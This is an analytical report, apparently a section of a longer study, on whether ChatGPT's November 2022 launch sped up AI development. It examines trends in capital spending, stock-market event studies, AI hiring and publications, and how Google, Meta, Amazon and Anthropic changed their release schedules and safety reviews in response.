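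That answer depends heavily on which years define the trend:

| Years that set the trend | Trend growth | Projected capex in 2025 ($ billion) | Excess in 2025 ($ billion) | Total excess to the end of 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 20% a year | 219 | 125 | 128 |
| 2018 to 2022 | 17% a year | 203 | 141 | 158 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 14% a year | 190 | 154 | 181 |
| 2021 to 2022 | 2% a year | 136 | 208 | 283 |
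| 2019 to 2021 | 30% a year | 353 | −9 | −151 |
| 2019 to 2022, as a straight line | $18 billion a year | 181 | 164 | 195 |
| 2019 to March 2023 (break at GPT-4) | 18% a year | 202 | 142 | 169 |

If the companies' spending had continued on its trend from 2019 to 2021, when Amazon was doubling its warehouse network, they would have spent slightly more in 2025 than they did with the AI boom. This does not mean that AI made no difference, since the pandemic building was never going to continue. A trend from 2021 to 2022 is no better a guide, because it includes the slump that followed and so more than doubles the estimated total excess. A trend over a longer period averages the pandemic building and the slump, so it is more reasonable but not necessarily correct.

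The last row moves the break from ChatGPT's launch to GPT-4's. It counts the first quarter of 2023 as part of the period before the launch and, for simplicity, assumes that spending was level over the twelve months to March. The excess grows by about $40 billion, even though it covers three fewer months, because another flat quarter lowers the trend against which the excess is measured. The increase does not mean that GPT-4 caused more spending than ChatGPT and GPT-4 together.

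Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, avoided the problem of the old trend by measuring only the new one. Its *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that capex at the four companies and Oracle grew by about 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 66% to 78%, and came close to half a trillion dollars in 2025. Each company defines capex differently when it talks to investors, so Epoch AI added up cash spending and new finance leases from their official filings and fitted a curve to the quarterly totals.

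The trend has held up well. Epoch predicted that the five companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But steady growth of 72% a year from mid-2023 doesn't show what caused the boom. Epoch's data begin in 2022, which leaves only five quarters before the fitted period. The curve also starts in a year when Amazon and Meta were cutting back, and a low starting point makes later growth look faster.

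The excesses in the table apply only to the scenario with no mass product. For a delayed launch, it makes more sense to shift the actual spending curve later. With spending growing 72% a year, a 104-day delay would lower it at any given date by about 14%, or roughly $49 billion for Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2025. That is well under half of the $125 billion in the table's first row. Even this estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that all the growth depended on a popular chatbot. Microsoft, for example, was already buying chips and negotiating with OpenAI before the launch.

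### Share prices around the launch

Share prices respond in days rather than years, so an event study can use a much narrower window. Its basic measure is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The researcher uses an earlier period to estimate α, the share's usual drift, and β, how strongly it moves with the market. For example, a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.2 should rise by 1.2% on a day when the market rises by 1%. If the share rises by 2% instead, the abnormal return is 0.8%. Adding up the daily abnormal returns over the window gives the total effect of the news.

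Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, applied the idea to ChatGPT's release, using publicly traded American companies. They first estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could do. They examined 19,265 work tasks and found 14% of them directly exposed, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*. They then combined the tasks into a score for each company's workforce and checked the scores against what companies said in calls with investors.

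Next they sorted the companies into five groups by score and constructed a hypothetical portfolio, "Artificial Minus Human", that bought shares in the most exposed fifth and bet against the least exposed fifth. The portfolio gains only if the first group does better than the second, so news that moves both equally cancels out. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, it earned 0.44% a day in the 2024 version of the paper (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues) and 5% in total in a later revision. The two figures are consistent, since 0.44% a day compounds to between 4% and 5% over ten or eleven trading days.

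That is a large movement for two weeks. The effect was stronger in companies that owned a lot of data, and it was separate from any effect on companies that might sell AI products. Investors may therefore have been thinking about what the technology could do for a company's own workforce.

ChatGPT's launch coincided with news that moved the stock market, which is a reason for caution. On the afternoon of 30 November 2022, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, indicated that the bank would soon raise interest rates more slowly, and American shares rose by about 3% that day. Companies that employ many programmers and analysts tend to gain more than others from cheaper borrowing. Comparing two groups of companies removes the effect that the news had on both equally, but not necessarily any extra gain to one group. Few investors could have grasped ChatGPT's importance on its first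 day, so a result that relied on the first day or two would also be suspect for that reason, while a gain spread over two weeks is easier to believe.

Even if the 5% is entirely due to ChatGPT, it measures how investors expected AI to change the profits of companies that might use it, not how much more anyone spent on developing AI. A bank's shares could rise because investors expected chatbots to answer its customers' letters, even if the bank spent nothing on AI development. The result is good evidence that the launch changed investors' beliefs, which is one step towards changing what they funded.

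Two other event studies provide limited further evidence. Pietrzak's *A trillion dollars race* looked at companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023. Information technology companies consistently gained from doing so, while financial and energy companies faced higher risks. But the companies chose whether and when to mention ChatGPT, and those with a promising AI product had the most reason to. GPT-4 was also released during this period.

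*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each release, the researchers sorted American companies by how closely their shares had moved with AI use over the previous 13 weeks, using weekly data that began only in 2024. Around the releases, shares in the most sensitive companies did better than shares in the least sensitive. So launches other than ChatGPT's could also move share prices, and investors would probably have reacted strongly to a GPT-4 chatbot in March 2023 if they had never seen a chatbot like it before.

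### Comparison groups and the 104 days before GPT-4

Comparing places that were more and less ready for AI is another way to remove general trends. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) does this for new companies. It divides the map into small squares and compares changes after ChatGPT's release in squares where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with changes in squares where no one had. If founding a company became easier everywhere, both groups should change alike, so only the difference between them counts as an effect of AI. The outcomes include how many shareholders and executives new companies had, and how much capital experienced founders registered compared with their previous company.

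This design accounts for interest rates and the business cycle much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, provided that the two kinds of place would otherwise have followed parallel trends. That is a strong assumption, since places with AI patents also tend to have more engineers and investors. The study is also about whether AI helps people found companies, not whether investors gave AI developers more money. One could compare venture funding for generative AI start-ups with funding for other software start-ups, but investors moved money from other software to generative AI. The comparison group would then lose funding because of ChatGPT, and the difference would overstate how much new money there was.

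None of these designs cleanly separates the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4. *AI as "Co-founder"* counts every quarter after the end of 2022 as "after ChatGPT", and GPT-4 came out in the first of those quarters. Capital spending responds even more slowly, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

The two-week window after 30 November comes closest to isolating ChatGPT's effect, since it ends three months before GPT-4's release. But rumours about GPT-4 were already circulating when ChatGPT came out, and anyone impressed by the chatbot had reason to expect a better one soon. Share prices reflect such expectations, so part of the 5% may have been an early reaction to GPT-4.

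The gap between exposed and unexposed companies opened after ChatGPT and widened further with GPT-4, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024). Subtracting one reaction from the other does not separate the effects of the two releases, because investors in March 2023 had already had three and a half months to get used to a capable chatbot. Had GPT-4 come first, it would have caused much of the surprise that ChatGPT did.

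## Hiring and research before and after the launch

An AI laboratory can turn extra money into better models only by buying computing power or hiring people, and training a researcher takes longer than making a chip. If ChatGPT's launch drew many people into AI, it could have sped up research for years. But employers across the economy, the leading laboratories and academic researchers reacted at very different speeds.

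### Job adverts fell before they rose

Lightcast, which collects job adverts from more than 51,000 websites, has the longest record. Lightcast counts an advert as an AI job if it mentions at least one skill on a list that the company updates every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*. The list is broad enough to include AI ethics and governance.

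Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes the results each year. The table gives shares of all American job adverts from four editions: *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (Stanford HAI, 2023), *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024), Kariuki (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, and *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). Where two editions disagree, the table gives both figures. One advert can count under several skills.

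| Year | Any AI skill | "Artificial intelligence" | Machine learning | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.7% | | | |
| 2022 | 1.9% or 2.0% | | | |
| 2023 | 1.6% or 1.4% | 0.46% | 0.68% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 1.8% | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.22% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 1.70% | 0.99% | 0.41% |

In 2023 the share of adverts asking for AI skills fell by at least a fifth. Hatton, in *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?*, attributed the fall to large employers such as Amazon and Deloitte, which advertised fewer jobs of every kind. Amazon's adverts also shifted from software developers towards drivers and packers. The fall rules out a general hiring rush in 2023, but it doesn't mean that companies had lost interest in AI.

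The jobs website Indeed has more frequent data. Its AI Tracker measures the share of adverts containing terms such as "machine learning", "data science" or "large language models", averaged over seven days. Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research group, reports that the number of such adverts almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022, then dropped quickly. AI hiring therefore began to fall about eight months before ChatGPT came out.

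The share of adverts mentioning AI began to recover in mid-2023, and the number of such adverts began to recover in late 2023. Indeed's researchers plausibly credit ChatGPT and other language models, but the timing fits GPT-4 just as well. The share reached 4.2% in December 2025 and 5.4% at the end of April 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026). These record shares partly reflect weak hiring elsewhere. At the end of 2025, the number of adverts mentioning AI was still below its early 2022 peak.

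### A new word or a new job

Job adverts asking for generative AI skills show the clearest break in these data. Their share grew more than tenfold in 2023, while the share for every other AI skill that Lightcast tracked fell. It grew another eightfold over the next two years. But few employers used the term "generative AI" before 2022. A company that wanted someone skilled in "natural language processing" in 2021 might have asked for "large language models" in 2024 for much the same job.

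The term "machine learning" is a better guide because employers were using it long before ChatGPT. Its share of adverts rose by less than half between 2023 and 2025, and from a low point. The share in Lightcast's most general category, "artificial intelligence", nearly quadrupled over the same period, so much of the growth came from adverts that mention AI loosely. The Indeed Hiring Lab examined the wording of adverts from July 2024 to June 2025 and found that 52% of those mentioning AI involved building AI tools or using models directly. About a quarter gave little idea of how the job would involve AI.

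The wording of AI job adverts keeps changing. In 2025 employers turned to the term "AI agents", meaning programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and a smaller share of adverts mentioned ChatGPT or chatbots.

Demand for AI skills had also been growing for many years. The Brookings Institution found that job adverts for AI skills had grown by almost 29% a year over 15 years, compared with 11% for job adverts in general, CBS News reported. The demand had been spreading beyond computing jobs since 2015, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The recovery after 2023 looks more like a return to this long rise, with some new vocabulary, than the start of it.

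Workers seem to have reacted even later than employers. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that job-seekers' searches for AI roles had grown persistently only since spring 2025. Even when the same keywords were used to count both, there were far fewer searches than adverts in early 2026.

### Growth at the leading laboratories

National job adverts cover banks and hospitals as well as AI developers, so they contain little information about the few thousand people who build the most capable models, and OpenAI's headcount is more informative.

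| Date | OpenAI employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 375 | Statement by Altman |
| November 2023 | At least 745 | Signatures on a staff letter |
| Mid-2024 | Over 2,000 | LinkedIn |
| November 2025 | More than 3,000 | Organization chart |
| July 2026 | About 4,500 | Organization chart |

The Observer reported Altman's figure and the LinkedIn count. The LinkedIn count may be too high because users enter their own employer. After the board dismissed Altman, employees threatened mass resignation in the staff letter, which is recorded in Stanford HAI's timeline for 2023. The last two figures come from charts in The Information by Palazzolo and Muppidi (*OpenAI*) and by Palazzolo alone (*OpenAI*).

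OpenAI's staff doubled every year on average between January 2023 and July 2026. This is probably the change in hiring that ChatGPT did the most to cause. OpenAI had little revenue before the launch, so it could hardly have employed thousands of people without a successful product or very patient investors. But many of the new employees must have worked on sales, customer support and running the service, so research staff probably grew more slowly than the total.

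Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022 and, according to The New York Times, about 160 a year later. Its April 2022 funding round could have paid for much of that growth without ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's headcount is harder to use as a measure of hiring because Google created the division in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The merger made the division much larger than DeepMind without any new hiring. Google also moved existing staff onto Bard.

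Meanwhile, technology companies were laying off far more people than the laboratories could hire. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's launch. In January 2023, Amazon confirmed about 18,000 cuts, Google 12,000 and Microsoft 10,000. Together, the four companies cut more than 130 times as many jobs as OpenAI had staff in January 2023.

The layoffs distort the two kinds of hiring data in opposite directions. They reduced job adverts just when ChatGPT might have increased them, so the adverts may understate its effect. They also made engineers easier to recruit, which would have helped OpenAI and Anthropic grow even without ChatGPT, so the growth of those companies may overstate its effect. Specialists in training large models probably remained scarce, since few of the people laid off had done such work.

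### Laboratories founded before and after the launch

Researchers were leaving large companies to found AI laboratories well before ChatGPT. In 2019, former Google researchers started Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Character.AI followed in November 2021. Suleyman's Inflection and Adept, which built software to operate other programs, both began in early 2022. Their founders came mainly from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI.

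Mistral AI in France, Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, 01.AI and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023, soon after the launch. According to Stanford HAI, 1,812 AI companies worldwide received their first funding that year, up 40.6% from 2022, though most of them had no plans to train a leading model.

New laboratories did not necessarily bring new people into the field. Mistral's founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta, where they were already building language models. Some of the movement later reversed. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and Google rehired Character.AI's founders along with part of their research team, according to the timeline in Kariuki's report. The launch probably made it easier to found a laboratory, but expertise grew much less than the number of companies did.

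DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had been buying AI chips in bulk for years, so it is also a poor example of a company that exists because of ChatGPT.

### Newcomers to language models

Research papers are better evidence of who entered the field. For *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2023), Movva, Balachandar and colleagues searched 418,000 computer science and statistics papers posted on the website arXiv between 1 January 2018 and 7 September 2023. They found 16,979 about language models and compared those from 2023 with those from the previous five years. Their search terms included the names of older models, such as BERT and GPT-2, so new vocabulary is less of a problem here than in job adverts.

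By mid-2023, 12% of all papers were about language models. Their share rose from 29% before 2023 to 55% in the section for language research, and from 0.8% to 16% in the section on computers and society.

Many of the authors were new to natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The share of first authors who had never posted an NLP paper rose from 41% in 2022 to 50% in 2023. Among last authors, who are usually senior researchers, it rose from 29% to 39%. Both shares had been flat or falling since 2018. The share of newcomers had last been this high in 2018, when BERT and similar models made language models much more useful. A technical advance could therefore draw in researchers without a popular chatbot.

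Movva and colleagues identified 2,746 new first authors in 2023, of whom 57% had published in another field, most often computer vision or machine learning. The newcomers tended to apply language models to images, the natural sciences or their own subjects. Experienced authors were more likely to study how the models reason, how to evaluate them or how to make them smaller. Most of the newcomers' work would therefore have done little to improve the next leading model.

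The rise in conference papers on language models came later and was larger. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of that year's papers.

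ChatGPT can't explain all of the rise in 2023. Two of the five conferences, ICLR and CVPR, had closed submissions before the launch, and they published almost a third of that year's papers. The number of papers on diffusion models, the method behind most image generators, grew even faster, from about 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023. As with BERT, a striking technical advance seems to have been enough to produce that growth.

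Whether the field as a whole grew faster after the launch depends on the starting year, as with capital spending. The number of papers accepted at the five conferences grew by an average of 31% a year between 2022 and 2025. That is only slightly faster than the 29% a year between 2017 and 2022, but much faster than the 17% a year between 2019 and 2022.

Another weakness of paper counts is that ChatGPT helps people write. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites Kwon and Yang's study of more than 218,000 computer science papers, which found that output increased after the launch. Some of the growth since 2022 may therefore come from faster writing rather than more researchers. The share of papers about language models is less vulnerable to this problem, because authors in other subjects could use the same help.

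### Companies published a smaller share

Technology companies' share of papers on language models fell even as the companies invested in the models. Three other studies help to date the change. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked for companies among the funders that papers acknowledged. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find papers with at least one author from a company. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) also looked at authors' employers.

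| Study | Sample | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences, 1998–2022 | Company funding | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 papers at five AI conferences, 2014–2024 | Company author | Peak in 2018–2021, then a decline |
| *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* | About 58,700 NLP papers | Company author | Peak of 36% in 2022 |
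| Movva and colleagues | 16,979 language model papers, 2018 to September 2023 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta | 19.3% before 2023, 13.0% in 2023 |

Companies' share of AI research was already shrinking before ChatGPT, but in language research the decline began later, at about the time of the launch. Google's share of language model papers fell from 6.7% to 3.8%, the largest drop of any institution. Movva and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more secretive as competition grew, or may have given basic research less priority. The growing number of academic papers would also have reduced companies' share, even if companies had published as much as before.

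Secrecy matters for the capability delay, d, because laboratories build on each other's published methods. If ChatGPT's success made companies hide useful results, it slowed their rivals somewhat while also bringing in money and staff. The size of this effect is unknown, and companies did not stop publishing important work. Of the 50 most cited language model papers of 2023, 30 had an author from a company.

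### From a new employee to a better model

GPT-4's main training ended before ChatGPT launched, so nobody who joined AI because of ChatGPT could have worked on it. An experienced researcher who joined an established lab in early 2023 could probably have learned the lab's software, contributed to a new training run, and influenced a leading model within six to twelve months.

A new laboratory usually needed longer. Mistral released a small model in September 2023, about five months after its founding, but that model was far less capable than GPT-4. xAI began in March 2023 and did not have a model competitive with the best until early 2025. DeepSeek, founded in July 2023, took about 18 months to release R1, which came close to OpenAI's public systems. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2023 would typically finish around 2028, though internships could have brought them into a laboratory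 sooner.

The extra hiring therefore probably had little effect on leading models before 2024. In the delayed-launch scenario, much of it would still have happened, a few months later. If OpenAI had kept doubling its staff every year but started 104 days late, it would have had about 18% fewer employees at any date, or roughly 3,700 instead of 4,500 in July 2026. The loss to research would probably have been smaller, since the company would have hired its most sought-after researchers first.

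## Release schedules before and after the launch

Companies can bring a release forward within weeks, long before new staff or data centres make a difference. Google did so after ChatGPT came out, and its change of plan is the best documented in the industry. At Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, much of the work had started earlier, so it is harder to tell which work the launch prompted and which it only sped up.

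### Google's "code red"

Grant and Metz of the New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. They had obtained a memo and an audio recording. Google had moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help release AI products before its conference in May.

The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Google's whole agenda changed in nine days. Staff of Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting on product safety. One Friday before Christmas, Walker told them the agenda had changed because Pichai wanted a range of AI products ready immediately. Walker would have to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, to drop its usual caution. If the nine days are counted from ChatGPT's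 launch, that Friday was 9 December, which fits an earlier Times report that the council met less than two weeks after the launch.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also returned for several meetings that month and approved plans for chatbot features in search. A slide presentation listed more than 20 products for 2023. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Decoder, Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every service with over a billion users.

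Pichai later denied ever instituting a "code red" and said he had asked teams "to move with urgency" (Kahn, 2023, *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*). He was rejecting the label and has never disputed that Google hurried. Pichai and Jeff Dean also defended Google's earlier caution at a staff meeting. Asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity, they said Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, AI News reported.

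### A chatbot in a hundred days

In March 2025, Wired published the fullest account of what followed, based on interviews with more than 50 current and former Google employees. Google gave Sissie Hsiao, who ran its voice assistant, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT and at first reassigned about 100 people to the work. Bard opened to the public on 21 March 2023, which was 102 days after Walker's Friday meeting if the dates above are right, so Google seems to have met its deadline almost to the day.

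According to Wired, Google brought forward its announcement of Bard to come before Microsoft's Bing event on 7 February. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that Pichai had told investors only a week earlier that new AI products would come "very soon". Pichai (2023) introduced Bard on 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey*, but at first only "trusted testers" could use it. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people.

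Google opened Bard to the public 43 days after announcing it, so competition with Microsoft may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the timing of the release. Rushing the announcement was still expensive. A screenshot in it contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and according to Kahn, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value within 48 hours of journalists reporting the error.

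Pichai has given two estimates of when Google would have released a chatbot had ChatGPT not launched. In October 2025 he said "maybe a few months". On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, he said that in another world Google "probably shipped that nine months later". He explained that in 2022 Google had no version of LaMDA fully trained with RLHF, and that the version he saw was too toxic to release. The incomplete training makes the longer estimate easier to believe, because it is a more specific obstacle than reputational risk.

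Bard first became available without a waiting list on 10 May 2023. Pichai's later estimate would have put such a release nine months after ChatGPT's launch, at the end of August, so by that estimate the pressure brought it forward by a little under four months. If it would otherwise have come about a year after the launch, the pressure brought it forward by almost seven months.

If Blake Lemoine's account is right, the time saved would be much shorter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), he said Google had planned to release LaMDA fully to the public at the end of 2022. But Google had fired him that summer, so he could not have known whether the plan, if there was one, survived until the winter. The products that the review council considered in December included a third version of AI Test Kitchen, due in May 2023, which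 suggests that another limited demo was still Google's ordinary next step.

### Plans that Google already had

The slides listed more than 20 products, too many for Google to have invented in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Some, such as a program for writing code and a tool for summarizing videos, were already in development. The "code red" probably did more to give these projects staff, a release date and permission to launch than to create them.

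Search followed the same pattern. Google employees had sent memos for years about adding chat to search, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and the company had been demonstrating AI-written answers internally since early 2022. In May 2023 it announced the Search Generative Experience, which put a short AI-written summary and links above the ordinary results. The feature was slow, sometimes copied text from websites, and had no settled way to carry advertising. Such summaries did not become a standard part of search until May 2024, according to a timeline in PPC Land (2026). ChatGPT's launch therefore hastened the experiment, but Google still took another year to turn it into an ordinary product.

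The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind matters more for later capabilities, because it put many of the company's best researchers in one division. Pichai and Hassabis announced it in *Google DeepMind* on 20 April 2023 and expected it to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis told staff that the work required "greater speed" and simpler decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). The division's first large project was a series of models that could handle images as well as text, which became Gemini.

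James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for technology and society, told Wired that he had urged the two laboratories to work together months earlier. If so, the merger was an older idea that ChatGPT sped up. He gave this account more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Around the time of the launch, he warned at a Fortune conference of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" from AI, as RTInsights' *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* reported. That warning is compatible with his having favoured closer cooperation between the laboratories.

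However, working together is a much smaller step than merging. DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more independence, until Google ended those talks in 2021. In a May 2026 interview summarized by PPC Land, Pichai compared the merger to telling Stanford and MIT to form a single department. He said it was part of his response to ChatGPT, along with weekly AI product reviews he ran himself. The launch probably caused the 2023 merger, even if the laboratories would have shared more work anyway. A popular GPT-4 chatbot in March 2023 could have prompted the same decision a few months later.

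### How Google shortened its reviews

Google normally assessed new AI products against its AI principles by consulting specialists in privacy, security and fairness and comparing each product with earlier cases. According to Google, a council of senior executives decided cases that could affect several products. In the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten this process, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

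Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) is the best evidence of what changed. It draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the review group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products for readiness in several categories. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, rather than the 99% reviewers might otherwise have required.

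Staff who tested Bard criticized it harshly. One reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. In February, an employee asked Google in an internal message not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. A Google spokesman told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

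Both sides agree that executives went ahead over reviewers' objections, but they dispute whether this was an improper shortcut or a normal decision by people entitled to make it. Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher whom Google had dismissed, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the critics inside Google had never had much power. But Google had refused to release Meena in 2020 on safety and fairness grounds, so the reviews had some influence, at least when executives had other worries about a release.

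Accounts like Bloomberg's and Wired's can show when a decision was made and who objected, but they provide little evidence of how typical it was, because employees who think a launch went badly have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who saw nothing unusual. Witnesses also cannot know whether Bard would have passed an unhurried review in the autumn of 2023, or whether executives would have overruled that review too.

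### Meta, Amazon and Anthropic

Meta was already trying to catch up before ChatGPT. In late summer 2022, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers spent five hours reviewing the company's computing capacity for AI, according to an internal memo of 20 September seen by Reuters (*Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI*, 2023). Its author described "a significant gap" in the company's tools and processes for developing AI and called for heavy investment (quoted in TechCentral). Meta had also reorganized its AI units that spring. After cancelling a large rollout of its own chip, it ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia processors in 2022, one source told Reuters (carried by Cyprus Mail, 2023).

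The memo is unusually good evidence because it dates from ten weeks before the launch. But Meta wanted the computing power largely for its main business, which depends on AI to select posts and advertisements, so the memo does not show that Meta had scheduled the release of a public assistant.

Llama, which Meta released on 24 February 2023, was also under way. It followed another Meta model, OPT-175B (Fortune, 2023). Meta said it trained Llama from December 2022 to February 2023, and the training data included copies of Wikipedia from June to August 2022. The researchers had therefore probably begun assembling the data before ChatGPT launched. The launch may have affected when and how Meta released Llama, but it was probably not the reason Meta built the model.

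Meta's generative AI group is a clearer response. Zuckerberg announced it on 27 February to "turbocharge" the company's work, and built it from teams already working on generative AI (Thorbecke, *Mark Zuckerberg looks to ‘turbocharge’ Meta’s AI tools after viral success*). Its leader, Ahmad Al-Dahle, reported to the chief product officer (Fortune, 2023), which brought the work closer to Facebook and Instagram. In April, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, promised commercial uses by December (Fortune, 2023). Meta already had the researchers and some of the technology, but the product group and the deadline were new.

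Meta employees also circulated memos in January 2023 urging the company to speed up its approval reviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. LeCun complained that BlenderBot "was boring because it was made safe". Pineau responded that the company always looked for efficient reviews but that making the right decisions came first. The memos are evidence of pressure on the reviews, but they don't establish that Meta shortened them.

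Evidence on Amazon's plans is thinner. The company previewed CodeWhisperer, a code-suggestion program, in June 2022, and its researchers presented a language model with 20 billion parameters that August. In April 2023 it announced Bedrock, a cloud service offering models from Amazon and other developers, and made it generally available in September. Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) described every technology giant as having begun to reorganize around generative AI. Amazon's earlier products are consistent with a plan for something like Bedrock but don't prove that one existed. The company would probably have sold access to language models eventually, since its cloud division's business is renting out computing.

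Anthropic had the most complete product before the launch, since it had already built Claude and chosen to hold it back. It began selling access in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Most people couldn't use Claude directly until July, when Anthropic opened a public chat page in the United States and Britain. Anthropic therefore took more than seven months to offer a comparable consumer product, even after ChatGPT had removed the main reason for waiting. Chinese companies also rushed to build chatbots, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, and Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023.

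### From a trained model to a release

If competition made companies less patient, the time between finishing a model and releasing it should have shrunk. Companies rarely publish when training ends, so a rough comparison is possible for only a few models.

| Model | Main training finished | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta) | January 2022 | May 2022 | About 4 months |
| GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT | Early 2022 | 30 November 2022 | About 8 to 11 months |
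| First Claude | Spring or summer 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Llama (Meta) | February 2023 | 24 February 2023 | Under a month |
| GPT-4.5 | September 2024 | 27 February 2025 | About 5 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Early version by 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | About 4 months or less |

The September 2024 date for GPT-4.5 comes from an unnamed source quoted by The Verge and is less certain than the others. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but it changed the model before release, so the final version was finished later.

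OpenAI doesn't seem to have rushed GPT-4. ChatGPT came out about halfway through the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and OpenAI still released GPT-4 in early 2023, as it had planned before ChatGPT's launch. This interval was somewhat shorter for OpenAI's later models. Meta's interval fell more sharply, from about four months to less than one for Llama, though Meta had less to prepare because only approved researchers could use Llama.

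These cases are too few to establish a trend, and the interval covers more than safety testing. A company may also be training the model to follow instructions, building a product around it or waiting for enough chips to serve customers. Newer models are even harder to compare because developers keep improving them through reinforcement learning until shortly before release, so a model may have no clear finishing date.

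### More releases, but not necessarily faster progress

Releases are easier to count. The table lists the main general language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google opened to outside users each year. It leaves out smaller versions, specialized models and updates that kept the same name. Any such list involves some judgement, especially about which updates count as new models.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
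|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | | | 1 |
| 2021 | | | | 0 |
| 2022 | text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | | | 2 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Claude, Claude 2, Claude 2.1 | LaMDA in Bard, PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 8 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 12 |

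The rate remained high in early 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and GPT-5.4 in March.

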